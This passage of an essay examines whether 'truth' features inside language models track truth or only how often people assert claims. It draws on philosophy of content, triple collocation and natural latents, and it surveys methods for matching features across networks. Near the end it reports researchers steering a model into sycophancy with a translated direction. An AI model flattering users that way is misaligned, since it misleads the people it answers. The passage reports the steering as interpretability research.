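The philosopher Dan Ryder's account comes closer to triangulation. It relies on a theory of the cerebral cortex called SINBAD, in which each branch of a nerve cell receives different inputs and adjusts itself until its output agrees with that of the other branches. If one branch receives information about an animal's shape and another about its sounds, they can agree reliably only by responding to something that explains why the shape and the sounds go together. In Ryder's thesis, *Neurosemantics*, the cell's function is to correspond to the source of correlation responsible for its tuning.

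A horse is one such source of correlation. Its mane, gait and whinny occur together because horses share an ancestry, much as the properties of water occur together because of its chemical structure. A cow at night may activate a horse cell, but cows did not tune the cell, so the response counts as an error. The distance problem also looks easier, because no single image on the retina explains why the mane goes with the whinny. Ryder argues in *On thinking of kinds* that naturalistic theories of content have handled kinds poorly, and he offers a solution of this sort.

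In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) accepts that the mechanism would produce detectors for the sources of correlations. He denies that Ryder needs biological functions to explain error, and proposes an alternative based on statistical relations and on how well a system categorises. But Roche and Sober include an earlier theory of Usher's among the probabilistic theories behind their list, and they prove that a theory of its form always favours the nearer cause. Ryder's appeal to what tuned the cell at least offers a reason to identify the cell's content with a cause beyond the retina.

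For a language model, it is hard to identify the source of a correlation. The training text contains many versions of the statement that Paris is the capital of France, which occur together because Paris is the capital. It also contains many versions of the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, which occur together because people repeat what they have heard. If a feature adapted to both kinds of correlation, their most general source is what people repeat. Ryder's account would then give the same answer as Fodor's, for a different reason.

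### Selection in animals and in networks

Ryder's theory is a form of teleosemantics, a family of theories that base a state's content on the function selection has given it, as in Petersen's comparison with the heart. These theories differ in how they identify that function. Ruth Millikan looks at how the organism uses the state. A toad's snap at a fly feeds the toad only if food is there, so the state that triggers the snap represents food. Her answer to the distance problem is that the state does not represent the pattern of light on the toad's retina, because that pattern does not feed the toad.

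Karen Neander concludes that the toad's state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the state has the function of responding to. On her view it doesn't represent the pattern of light, because the toad responds to the light as a means of responding to the object. Her disagreement with Millikan shows the main weakness of teleosemantics. Where toads evolved, most of the small, dark, moving things they met were food, so a history of selection fits both "food" and "small, dark and moving".

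Nicholas Shea gives a more general version. He asks which correlation directly explains why a system succeeds at its task. The toad's state is correlated with a pattern of light, but that correlation helps to explain a successful snap only because the pattern usually comes from prey. Shea also allows functions to come from learning or design, which helps with the best-known objection to this family of theories. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of a man. This Swampman behaves as the man would, but his states have no history of selection, so on the classical theories they represent nothing. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but argues that they acquire it as he learns from the results of his actions.

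In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects to making success essential to representation. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map of Toronto. For Yetman, it is enough that a state carries information about a property, the system can exploit that information to behave robustly in ways related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. These conditions don't mention history, so Swampman could meet them. Yetman remains neutral on the distance problem for language models, which is whether they represent the wider world or only features of text.

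Unlike Swampman, a trained network has a history of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of natural selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce the loss much as evolution keeps the traits that improve fitness. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and weight adjustments are not, since both processes supply a standard by which a state can succeed or fail. On this view, a feature that an untrained network has by luck would represent nothing, however closely it correlated with horses.

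What the truth feature represents then depends on what its training rewarded. A model trained to predict the next word of ordinary text does better if it predicts the myth about the brain where people tend to repeat it, so this training selects for tracking what people assert. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make a chatbot helpful and accurate. When fine-tuning favours states because they lead to correct answers, success depends on the facts. They suggest more tentatively that text prediction may be enough in formal domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if it tracks the position on the board.

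A feature could therefore change what it tracks during fine-tuning while its activations on most statements stayed the same. However, graders reward the answers they believe are correct, and some of those may be false. If graders believe a myth that also appears in the training text, fine-tuning selects for agreement with them. Two chatbots that learned from similar graders then share one more proxy for truth, which is agreement with those graders.

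Selection can also favour a referent that doesn't cause the feature. Goldstein and Levinstein borrow an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, in which a barometer represents a coming storm. A fall in air pressure moves the needle and causes the storm, and given the pressure, the two are independent. People read barometers because they care about the storm, and a language model's training similarly rewards features that help predict the next word, which the model has not yet seen. Equating content with the common cause would rule out such cases by definition.

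### Wimsatt's warning about false independence

None of these theories lets a researcher determine what a feature refers to from the agreement between networks. Agreement can still be evidence, and the philosopher William Wimsatt's 1981 essay "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination" is the classic account of what it is evidence for. He called a result robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. We trust that a table is real partly because we see and feel its edges in the same place. Any one method may mislead, but many methods are unlikely to mislead in the same way if their sources of error are unrelated.

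Wimsatt was equally interested in cases where this reasoning goes wrong. His main example of illusory robustness came from evolutionary biology, where a series of mathematical models had all implied that selection between groups of organisms could seldom have much effect. In a 1978 review, the biologist Michael Wade showed that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection. The models gave the same result because of those assumptions, so adding another model of the same kind would have made the conclusion look stronger without making it more likely to be true.

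Wimsatt's test separates what is real from what is an artefact of one method. A shared proxy, such as how often people assert a statement, passes this test because it is also a real fact about the world. If three truth features agree, that is good evidence that they respond to something outside any one training run, but they may be responding to how often a statement is asserted. Their agreement therefore gives only the illusion of support for the more specific claim that they track truth. For that claim, networks count as independent only if they differ in their exposure to the suspected proxy, and changing the seed does not change that exposure.

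## What agreement among three or more measurements can establish

If the noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others, three features are enough to work out how closely each one follows their common cause, even if nobody has measured that cause or knows what it is. Psychologists have used this result to study mental tests, and meteorologists use it to check wind instruments. It provides more information than counting matches would, but three features give almost no way to test the assumptions it depends on.

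### Recovering three loadings from three correlations

Take the three truth features again. A researcher runs the same statements through all three language models and standardises each feature's activations, which means shifting and rescaling them so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. The researcher imagines doing the same to the truth of the statements, T, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. The simplest model of the three features is then

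F₁ = a₁T + e₁

F₂ = a₂T + e₂

F₃ = a₃T + e₃

The first feature's loading, a₁, equals its correlation with T. The noise term e₁ covers everything else that affects the feature. The model requires the three noise terms to be independent of T and of one another.

The correlation between two standardised readings is the average of their product. For features 1 and 2, multiplying out gives

r₁₂ = a₁a₂ avg(T²) + a₁ avg(Te₂) + a₂ avg(Te₁) + avg(e₁e₂)

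The average of T² is 1, and independence makes the other three averages zero, so r₁₂ = a₁a₂. In the same way, r₁₃ = a₁a₃ and r₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying the first two correlations gives a₁²a₂a₃, and dividing by the third leaves

a₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃

Every quantity on the right comes from comparing features with one another. In an invented example, the loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A researcher who knows only the correlations can calculate 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81 and take the square root to get the first loading, 0.9. The corresponding formulas for the other two features give 0.8 and 0.7.

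Two features are not enough because they give one equation with two unknowns. A correlation of 0.72 fits loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, 1 and 0.72, or about 0.85 each. It shows only that neither loading is below 0.72. If the two networks are repeats of one training run, the researcher might assume that their loadings are equal, but can't test that assumption with the correlation alone. A third feature adds one unknown and two equations, which makes three equations with three unknowns.

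The formula does not determine the sign, because the three features would have the same correlations with one another if they were all active on false statements instead of true ones. Looking at a few activations shows which is the case.

### From mental tests to wind

The reasoning comes from factor analysis, a family of methods that explain correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved variables. The psychologist Charles Spearman, who founded factor analysis, suggested in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) that all intellectual activities share one fundamental function. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), he divided each mental test score into a general factor, g, which is the same for one person across all the tests, and a factor specific to that test. His first estimates of the ratio of g's influence to that of the specific factor were 15 to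 1 for talent in classics and 1 to 4 for talent in music.

Spearman wrote that he had identified g "by site rather than by nature", and compared this to betting on a card by putting money on its back without looking at its face. Whether g was intelligence was a separate question. Similarly, the formula gives the three features' loadings on whatever they share, and calling that variable T was an assumption.

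Earth scientists call the method triple collocation. Stoffelen (1998) introduced it in *Toward the true near-surface wind speed* to calibrate instruments when none of them gives the true wind. He combined readings from buoys, a satellite radar and a weather forecasting model for the same places and times.

McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014), in *Extended triple collocation*, set out the algebra for readings that nobody has standardised. Each instrument has an unknown sensitivity to the wind and an unknown amount of noise, and the variability of the wind is also unknown. That makes seven unknowns, but three instruments supply only six variances and covariances. The solution is to combine each instrument's sensitivity with the variability of the wind into one quantity, which leaves six unknowns. If Q₁₂ is the covariance of instruments 1 and 2, and Q₁₁ is the variance of instrument 1, then

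noise variance of instrument 1 = Q₁₁ − Q₁₂Q₁₃ / Q₂₃

squared correlation of instrument 1 with the true wind = Q₁₂Q₁₃ / (Q₁₁Q₂₃)

The second formula is the same as the one for a₁². McColl and colleagues applied both formulas to tens of thousands of matched wind readings. For one satellite product, they estimated a correlation of 0.985 with the true east–west wind. Its north–south readings were the noisiest of the three satellite products but not the least correlated with the true wind, possibly because the product was more sensitive to changes in the wind. So a noisy feature may follow the common cause better than a less noisy one.

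They also cite a recommended sample of about 500 matched readings and warn that outliers can badly distort the covariances. This matters for sparse autoencoder latents because each is inactive on most inputs, so a few statements may supply nearly all of its variation.

### The same numbers from a proxy

In a variation of the invented example, all three features respond to a proxy, P, which is how often people assert a statement. P has a correlation of 0.8 with truth. The features have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on P, and truth affects them only through P, so each feature's correlation with truth is its loading multiplied by 0.8.

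| | All three respond to truth | All three respond to the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations among the features | 0.72, 0.63, 0.56 | 0.72, 0.63, 0.56 |
| Loadings from the formula | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| Correlations with truth | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.64, 0.56 |
| Correlations with the proxy | 0.72, 0.64, 0.56 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| Partial correlation of features 1 and 2, given truth | 0 | 0.49 |
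| Partial correlation of features 1 and 2, given the proxy | 0.49 | 0 |

A comparison of features provides only the first two rows, and they are identical. A researcher who treated the loadings as correlations with truth would report 0.9 for a feature whose real correlation is 0.72.

The other rows require someone to label the statements as true or false and to estimate how often people assert them. The partial correlation is what remains of the correlation between two features after removing what a third variable linearly predicts of each. For truth it is

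r₁₂ given T = (r₁₂ − r₁ₜr₂ₜ) / √[(1 − r₁ₜ²)(1 − r₂ₜ²)]

where r₁ₜ is the correlation between feature 1 and T. In the proxy case, this is (0.72 − 0.72 × 0.64) / √(0.4816 × 0.5904), or about 0.49. The partial correlation given P is zero because P screens off the features from each other. These figures can tell the two cases apart but, like a decorrelated test set, only for a proxy that someone has thought of.

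### When two features share an error

The formula also gives wrong loadings when only some of the features share an error. In the earlier case, all three features respond to truth, with real loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If models 1 and 2 learned from the same collection of popular science articles and so make some of the same mistakes, the shared error could raise r₁₂ from 0.72 to 0.82 and leave the other two correlations unchanged. The formula would then give loadings of about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.66.

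The two features with a shared error therefore look better than they are, and feature 3, whose errors are independent of theirs, looks worse than it is. A researcher keeping only the most trustworthy features might discard feature 3. The formula would give an impossible result only if the shared error were much larger. For instance, at r₁₂ = 0.90, the loading of feature 1 would be slightly above 1.

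Meteorologists have the same problem. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (Vandal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two satellite methods of measuring wind with radiosondes, instruments carried by weather balloons. Both satellite methods track patches of cloud and moisture in the same kind of imagery, while a balloon measures the wind at a single drifting point. The satellite methods therefore share an error that the balloon lacks, and this error is counted as the balloon's in the calculation. The balloons' estimated error was 3.7 to 4.9 metres per second, well above the instrument's known error. Vandal and colleagues treat that estimate as an upper limit and the satellites' estimated errors as lower limits, because they can't determine the size of the shared error by comparing only three systems.

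The error estimates can still show which satellite method is better, since the shared error affects both equally. For images in one wavelength band sensitive to water vapour, the new method's estimated error was 3.31 metres per second and the established method's was 3.76. Similarly, the ratio of the first two loadings in the invented example is r₁₃ / r₂₃, which doesn't involve r₁₂, so 0.96 and 0.85 are in the same proportion as 0.9 and 0.8. Features with a shared error can be compared with each other more safely than with one whose error is independent.

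Vandal and colleagues left out a fourth source, ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining a forecasting model with observations, including the balloon readings and the established satellite winds. If they had included ERA5, its estimated error would have fallen towards zero, because it already contained the readings it would have been compared with. The estimated error of a network that had copied the others would be too low for the same reason.

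Vogelzang and Stoffelen suggest in *Triple collocation* that researchers were slow to adopt the method, even for wind, partly because it requires three independent measurement systems.

### What a fourth feature adds

A fourth feature makes it possible to check the model as well as use it. If all four features respond to one common cause and have independent noise, then

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

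because each product equals a₁a₂a₃a₄. Spearman called this the tetrad equation, and it was his main evidence for g. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* describes the differences between these products as the best-known constraints that a factor model places on its data. In a one-factor model, all of them are zero.

If a fourth feature has a loading of 0.6, its correlations with the other three are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. Without a shared error, the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are all 0.302. When an error shared by features 1 and 2 raises r₁₂ to 0.82, the first product rises to 0.344 and the other two stay the same. The mismatch shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but not whether features 1 and 2 share an error or features 3 and 4 do, because either would raise the first product. A fifth feature can distinguish the two cases. If the products are equal for features 1, 3, 4 and 5 but unequal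 when the group includes both 1 and 2, then features 1 and 2 share the error.

The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish shared error from chance. Spearman gives a formula for how much these differences vary by chance. For 1,000 statements, the typical chance difference in this example is about 0.019, so a gap of 0.042 would probably be noticeable. For 100 statements, it is about 0.061, so the same gap would be indistinguishable from chance.

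Extra noise in one feature does not invalidate the check. It lowers all of that feature's correlations by the same factor, and each product contains exactly one of those correlations, so the products all fall by that factor too.

Researchers can also run this check by swapping one partner for another. With the shared error, feature 1 has a loading of 0.96 when calculated from features 1, 2 and 3, but 0.90 when calculated from features 1, 3 and 4. McColl and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they changed the satellite product in their comparison. The estimates for the buoys and the forecasting model should have stayed the same, but they shifted by more than sampling error could explain. They attributed the shift to small violations of the statistical model's assumptions or to imperfect corrections for shared error. With more instruments, researchers can include some shared errors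 in the calculation, as Vogelzang and Stoffelen did in *Quadruple collocation analysis of in-situ, scatterometer, and NWP winds*.

Spearman found shared errors among his mental tests too. Crossing out every *a* on a printed page and crossing out every *e* had far more in common than g could explain. Marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation were also too closely correlated, partly because some of the children had been learning Latin for longer. He treated two tests as different only as long as the tetrad equation held. That is a reasonable way to find overlaps, but a researcher who drops features until the rest pass can't then present the result as independent confirmation that the remaining features share one cause.

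An error common to all the features can escape the check completely. The proxy case shows why. With a correlation of 0.8 between P and T, the standardised proxy is

P = 0.8T + 0.6E

where E is the part of assertion that truth doesn't predict, such as the popularity of a myth. A feature that responds to P takes in T and E in the same fixed proportion, 0.8 to 0.6. Since every other feature does the same, the mixture behaves exactly like a single common cause and all the products agree, however many features the researcher adds.

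If the features reflected E in different proportions, the products would generally differ, but perhaps not by enough to notice. Suppose the four features respond to truth, and a separate error shared by all of them adds 0.10 to every correlation. The products become 0.426, 0.423 and 0.422. With 1,000 statements, chance typically produces differences of about 0.015, so even an error this large would almost certainly go unnoticed.

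Passing the check does not even show that there is one common cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson constructed scores by adding together many small, independent factors, none of which entered every test, and the tetrad equation still held almost perfectly. The same could happen with features. Suppose there are 1,000 independent cues of equal weight, such as a familiar name or a confident phrase. One feature adds up a random 81% of them, another 64% and a third 49%. Apart from chance variation, the correlation between two features is the square root of the product of their shares, so the correlations are again 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Spearman replied that such scores could equally well be divided into a general and a specific part, which is mathematically correct, and that Thomson's proposal was a theory about what g consisted of. But someone who wants to know what a feature tracks still needs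 to find out whether the general part is truth or a thousand separate cues.

### Natural latents

The three-feature formula estimates how strongly three given features follow a common cause. John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when two systems that make the same predictions must share any variable. They start from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that two theories can make identical predictions even if their internal workings are completely different.

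*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, each with a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model predicts two observables, X₁ and X₂, and contains a latent variable, Λ. "Latent" is used here in the older statistical sense of a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly, not in the sense used for sparse autoencoders. The standard example is a container of gas, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions and Λ is the temperature.

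A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: Λ screens off X₁ and X₂ from each other

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Redundancy means that either observable alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas very nearly meets both conditions. One region is enough to estimate it, and once it is known, the details of that region give almost no information about the details of another.

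Their first theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. The mediator accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. A redundant variable can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and the mediator must contain it.

The second theorem applies this to Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and whose latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient by the first theorem. It is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, as each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice must therefore be able to recover her variable from either observable alone. If both agents have natural latents, each can work out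 the other's.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions that allow for small errors. In their example, a coin has an unknown bias, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then repeats the experiment. The second batch nearly always reveals the majority in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

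Redundancy is a much stronger requirement than any in the one-factor model. A feature with a loading of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance of T unexplained, so it doesn't determine T. Large groups of features might determine T more accurately, just as 500 rolls of a loaded die give a far better estimate of its bias than one roll.

The assumption of identical predictions is harder to meet, because real networks differ at least slightly in what they predict, and the theorems tolerate only some of these differences. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes a "tiny mixtures" problem, in which arguably small differences between two agents' predictions can make the theorems fail badly. The agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, since they expect different results. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. The theorem guarantees only that some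 function maps Bob's variable to Alice's, and in a network that function might be too complicated for a linear probe to find.

None of the conditions involves truth, and a proxy can satisfy them better than truth does. Let X₁ and X₂ be two large collections of web pages, each with thousands of pages that either repeat or deny a given statement. Let Λ be the share of pages on the web that repeat it. Either collection is enough to estimate this share quite accurately, and once the share is known, one collection provides almost no further information about the other. The share is therefore an approximate natural latent, like the bias of Carol's coin.

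Truth meets neither condition. Neither collection reliably shows whether a popular claim is true. Even someone who knows that a claim is false can infer from seeing it often in the first collection that it is probably common in the second. So if two models make the same predictions about these pages and fully explain the connection between the collections, the theorem guarantees that both contain the information needed to work out how often people assert a statement, but not that they represent whether the statement is true.

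The result depends on the choice of observables. For a long addition, X₁ could be a careful student's written answer and X₂ a calculator's display. Each gives the correct total nearly every time, and their rare mistakes are unrelated, so the natural latent is the correct total, even if nobody has written it down before.

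## Matching features across separately trained networks

The calculations with three truth features assumed that someone had already found all three. In practice, a researcher starts with a feature in one network and has to search thousands of candidates in another for its counterpart, which may not exist. How the researcher chooses the counterpart affects how closely the two features seem to agree.

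### Why comparing directions fails

A direction is a list of numbers, one per neuron. The lists for a truth feature in two different networks often have different lengths, so they can't be compared number by number. For example, at each step, a layer of the language model Llama-3.2-1B produces 2,048 activations, while a layer of Gemma-3-1B produces 1,152.

Even when two networks' layers have the same number of neurons, feature directions can't be compared number by number, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only the first carries the truth feature, so the feature's direction is (1, 0). If we swap the neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same outputs, but the truth feature's direction becomes (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the old one. Separate training runs can also spread the same features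 over their neurons in different mixtures, which rotates the whole space.

A researcher can run both networks on the same sentences and check whether two features, one from each network, are active on the same ones, regardless of the features' directions.

### Recording and correlating activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different models split the same text differently. One may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go through both tokenized versions of a text in parallel. Where the tokens differ, they extend whichever stretch is shorter until both contain the same characters. They then compare activations over the matching stretches.

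In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended the method to four models. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a stretch of text, when the model has read the whole stretch. A single token from each model was enough in 93% of cases. The failures were mostly in scripts such as Khmer and in long strings of digits.

The result is a table for each network, with a row for every matched position in the text and a column for every feature. The researcher standardises each column, as with the three truth features, and correlates every feature in one network with every feature in the other. If each network's dictionary has 32,768 latents, there are more than a billion pairs.

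With that many pairs, some will correlate by chance, especially when latents are sparse. If two latents are each active on only one token in the sample, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1, even if they track different things. Ognev and colleagues therefore matched only latents that were active at least ten times.

A random baseline shows how much agreement to expect by chance. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, shuffled the feature pairs and recalculated their scores. This works for a score that describes a whole set of pairs, but it is too lenient for one feature's best match. That match is the highest of thousands of correlations, so it would exceed the average random pair even if the second network had no counterpart. A fairer baseline repeats the whole search for matches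 after shifting one network's activations along the text, so that they no longer line up with the other's. It also helps to choose each feature's partner on half of the text and measure their correlation on the other half.

### Choosing partners

Here are some invented correlations between three features of network A and three of network B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
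| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The simplest rule matches each feature in A to the feature in B it correlates with most. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and B2 is left unmatched. The three correlations add up to 2.35.

A one-to-one assignment uses each feature in B only once and makes the total as large as possible. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2 at 0.30, for a total of 1.80. Pairing A1 with its second-best match, B2, leaves B1 for A2 and raises the total to 2.25, the highest of the six possible assignments. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all, which would be impractical for thousands of features.

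One-to-one assignment is useful for measuring how well two networks match overall, but it can be misleading about a single feature. A1 lost its best partner because of A2, although A1 hadn't changed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared the two rules on image networks and found that where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. They suggested that one network might use six units for human faces where another uses five. A one-to-one assignment would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one.

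For triangulation, it is safer to look at the whole row and prefer pairs in which each feature is the other's best match, as with A1 and B1. With three networks, one can also check whether a truth feature's best matches in the second and third networks are each other's best matches. If they are not, the three features are poor candidates for responses to a single cause.

Even a perfect search finds only the feature that behaves most like the first one. Suppose the feature in network A tracks how often people assert a statement, with a loading of 0.9, and assertion correlates with truth at 0.8. Network B has one feature that tracks assertion and another that tracks truth, each with a loading of 0.9. A's feature then correlates at 0.81 with B's assertion feature and at 0.65 with its truth feature, so the search correctly returns the assertion feature. A researcher who had labelled A's feature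 "truth" would then mislabel B's feature too. If B had no assertion feature, the search would return the truth feature at 0.65, and the researcher might accept as a match two features that track different things.

### Comparing whole layers

Some methods avoid choosing partners by comparing one layer with another as a whole. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. In its linear form,

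CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, and the denominator puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. Reordering or rotating the neurons of either network leaves the score unchanged.

A high CKA score does not show that two networks share a particular feature. If one network has 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance, and a second has 99 of them plus an unrelated one, their CKA is 0.99 whichever feature is missing, including truth. If the missing feature and its replacement each have a tenth of the standard deviation of the others, the CKA is above 0.99999.

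Stitching is a more practical comparison. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a linear map, trains only the map, and checks how well the hybrid performs. In a simpler version, the researcher trains the map to predict the second network's activations from the first's. Ognev and colleagues fitted such maps between their four language models, and the maps explained 61% of the variance on average. An overall score can again miss a mismatch in an individual feature, since a hybrid could lose the truth feature and still do well on a task that rarely needs it. But a researcher can also use the fitted map to translate a single direction from one network into the other, then test what the translated direction does.

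### What identical predictions would guarantee

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, two models that make identical predictions must have last layers related by a linear map. For a language model, let f(x) be the activation vector in the last layer after reading the text x, and let g(y) be the vector of weights for a possible next token y. The model's prediction is

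p(y given x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y′. Suppose a second model, with vectors f\* and g\* of the same length d, gives the same probability to every token after every text. If we divide the probability of y by that of some fixed token y₀, the sums cancel. Taking logarithms leaves

f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = f\*(x) · [g\*(y) − g\*(y₀)]

This holds for every token. Writing it out for d different tokens, and stacking the vectors in brackets as the rows of two square matrices G and G\*, gives

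G f(x) = G\* f\*(x)

If the tokens are varied enough for G to have an inverse, then

f(x) = A f\*(x), where A = G⁻¹G\*

The same matrix A works for every text, so the two last layers differ only by a linear map. The theorem can't guarantee a closer match, because we could apply any invertible linear map to one model's last layer and undo it in the output weights without changing any prediction. The neurons in the two layers therefore need not match one to one.

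This makes some agreement between networks weaker evidence that a probe tracks truth. A linear probe with weights w on the first model has a counterpart on the second, with weights Aᵀw, that gives the same answer on every text. If the first probe tracks how often people assert a statement, so does the second. If we already know that the models make the same predictions, the probes' agreement is no further evidence that they track truth.

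Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and near agreement isn't enough. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models' predictions can be very close, as measured by the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence, while their internal representations are dissimilar. The theorem also covers only the last layer, but researchers often look for features in the middle of a network, where they have to measure how well features match.

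### Searches for shared neurons

Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in random seed and were each about 59% accurate. For each unit in one network, they looked for the best match in the same layer of another. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Using mutual information instead of correlation made little difference, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

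Li and colleagues then tried to predict each unit from several units of the other network, with a penalty for using many. Good predictions used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks learn the same small subspaces but span them with different units. So a truth feature that matches no single neuron in another network may still match a combination of a few. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, so it remains unclear whether the networks had learned different things or the method had missed what they shared.

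In 2023, Dravid and colleagues reported "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual concepts in image models with different designs and tasks, including image generators and classifiers. Such matches are stronger evidence than agreement between repeated training runs, because they rule out explanations that depend on one design or one task. For language models, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared every neuron across five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. Only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they were active on the same inputs across versions, and many of these had a clear interpretation.

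If networks store features in superposition, few single neurons should match across networks, and sparse autoencoder latents should match more often. Lan and colleagues paired each latent with its best match in another model, comparing only models that split text into the same tokens. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, and pairs with no keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each latent most strongly. After they also removed latents that shared a partner, about 20% of the pairs usually remained.

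They then tested whether the surviving latents had similar relationships to one another in both models. One measure, SVCCA, finds the linear combinations of the two sets of directions that correlate most strongly. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, it gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. So the two sets of directions line up well after a linear transformation, but the distances between latents are much less similar.

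These scores cover only the latents that passed the filters. A truth feature might not have been among them, because its strongest activations could fall on different words in each model. Lan and colleagues also found that matching latents pair by pair can produce different results from matching whole sets. Some sets of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

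### Dictionaries trained on several networks at once

A researcher can train one dictionary for several networks instead of training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between measuring how similar two systems are, bringing their representations into a shared space, and changing one system to make it more like the other. A joint dictionary creates a shared space without changing the networks.

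Universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan and colleagues developed for image models in 2025, give each network its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen network produces the latents, and every decoder learns to reconstruct its own network's activations from them. A crosscoder instead combines the activations of all the networks into one set of latents. Each latent has a direction in every network, so latent 500 is the same latent in all of them and no matching is needed.

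Training rewards latents that help to reconstruct both networks, so a crosscoder tends to find shared features even where the networks differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken countered this by reserving some latents for each network alone. In an artificial test where they knew the right answer, this method found more of the features that only one network had, but it usually also produced more false positives.

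They applied the method to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. To check that the shared latents corresponded across the two models, they took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found independently of the crosscoder, and translated it into Qwen through the shared latents. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it sycophantic in a very similar way.

One latent reserved for Qwen controlled how closely the model's answers followed the views of the Chinese Communist Party, and one reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Each had a strong effect in its own model, but when Jiralerspong and Bricken translated the directions with a separately trained stitching map, they did not have the same effect in the other model. The Chinese feature appeared in every training run, but the American one appeared in only two of three runs that differed in seed,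 so failing to find a feature is weak evidence that a model lacks it. Most of the reserved latents did not reflect any meaningful difference in behaviour. Even one that does shows only that the other model has no equivalent direction, since Llama may well contain information about the party's views.

### One dictionary for four language models

SharedSAE (Ognev et al., September 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to give several language models one dictionary. It covers Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four model families and use four different tokenizers. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, and each model has its own encoder and decoder.

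For each piece of text, the encoders produce four lists of activations, a₁ to a₄, with one number per latent. Training keeps the 128 latents with the largest values of

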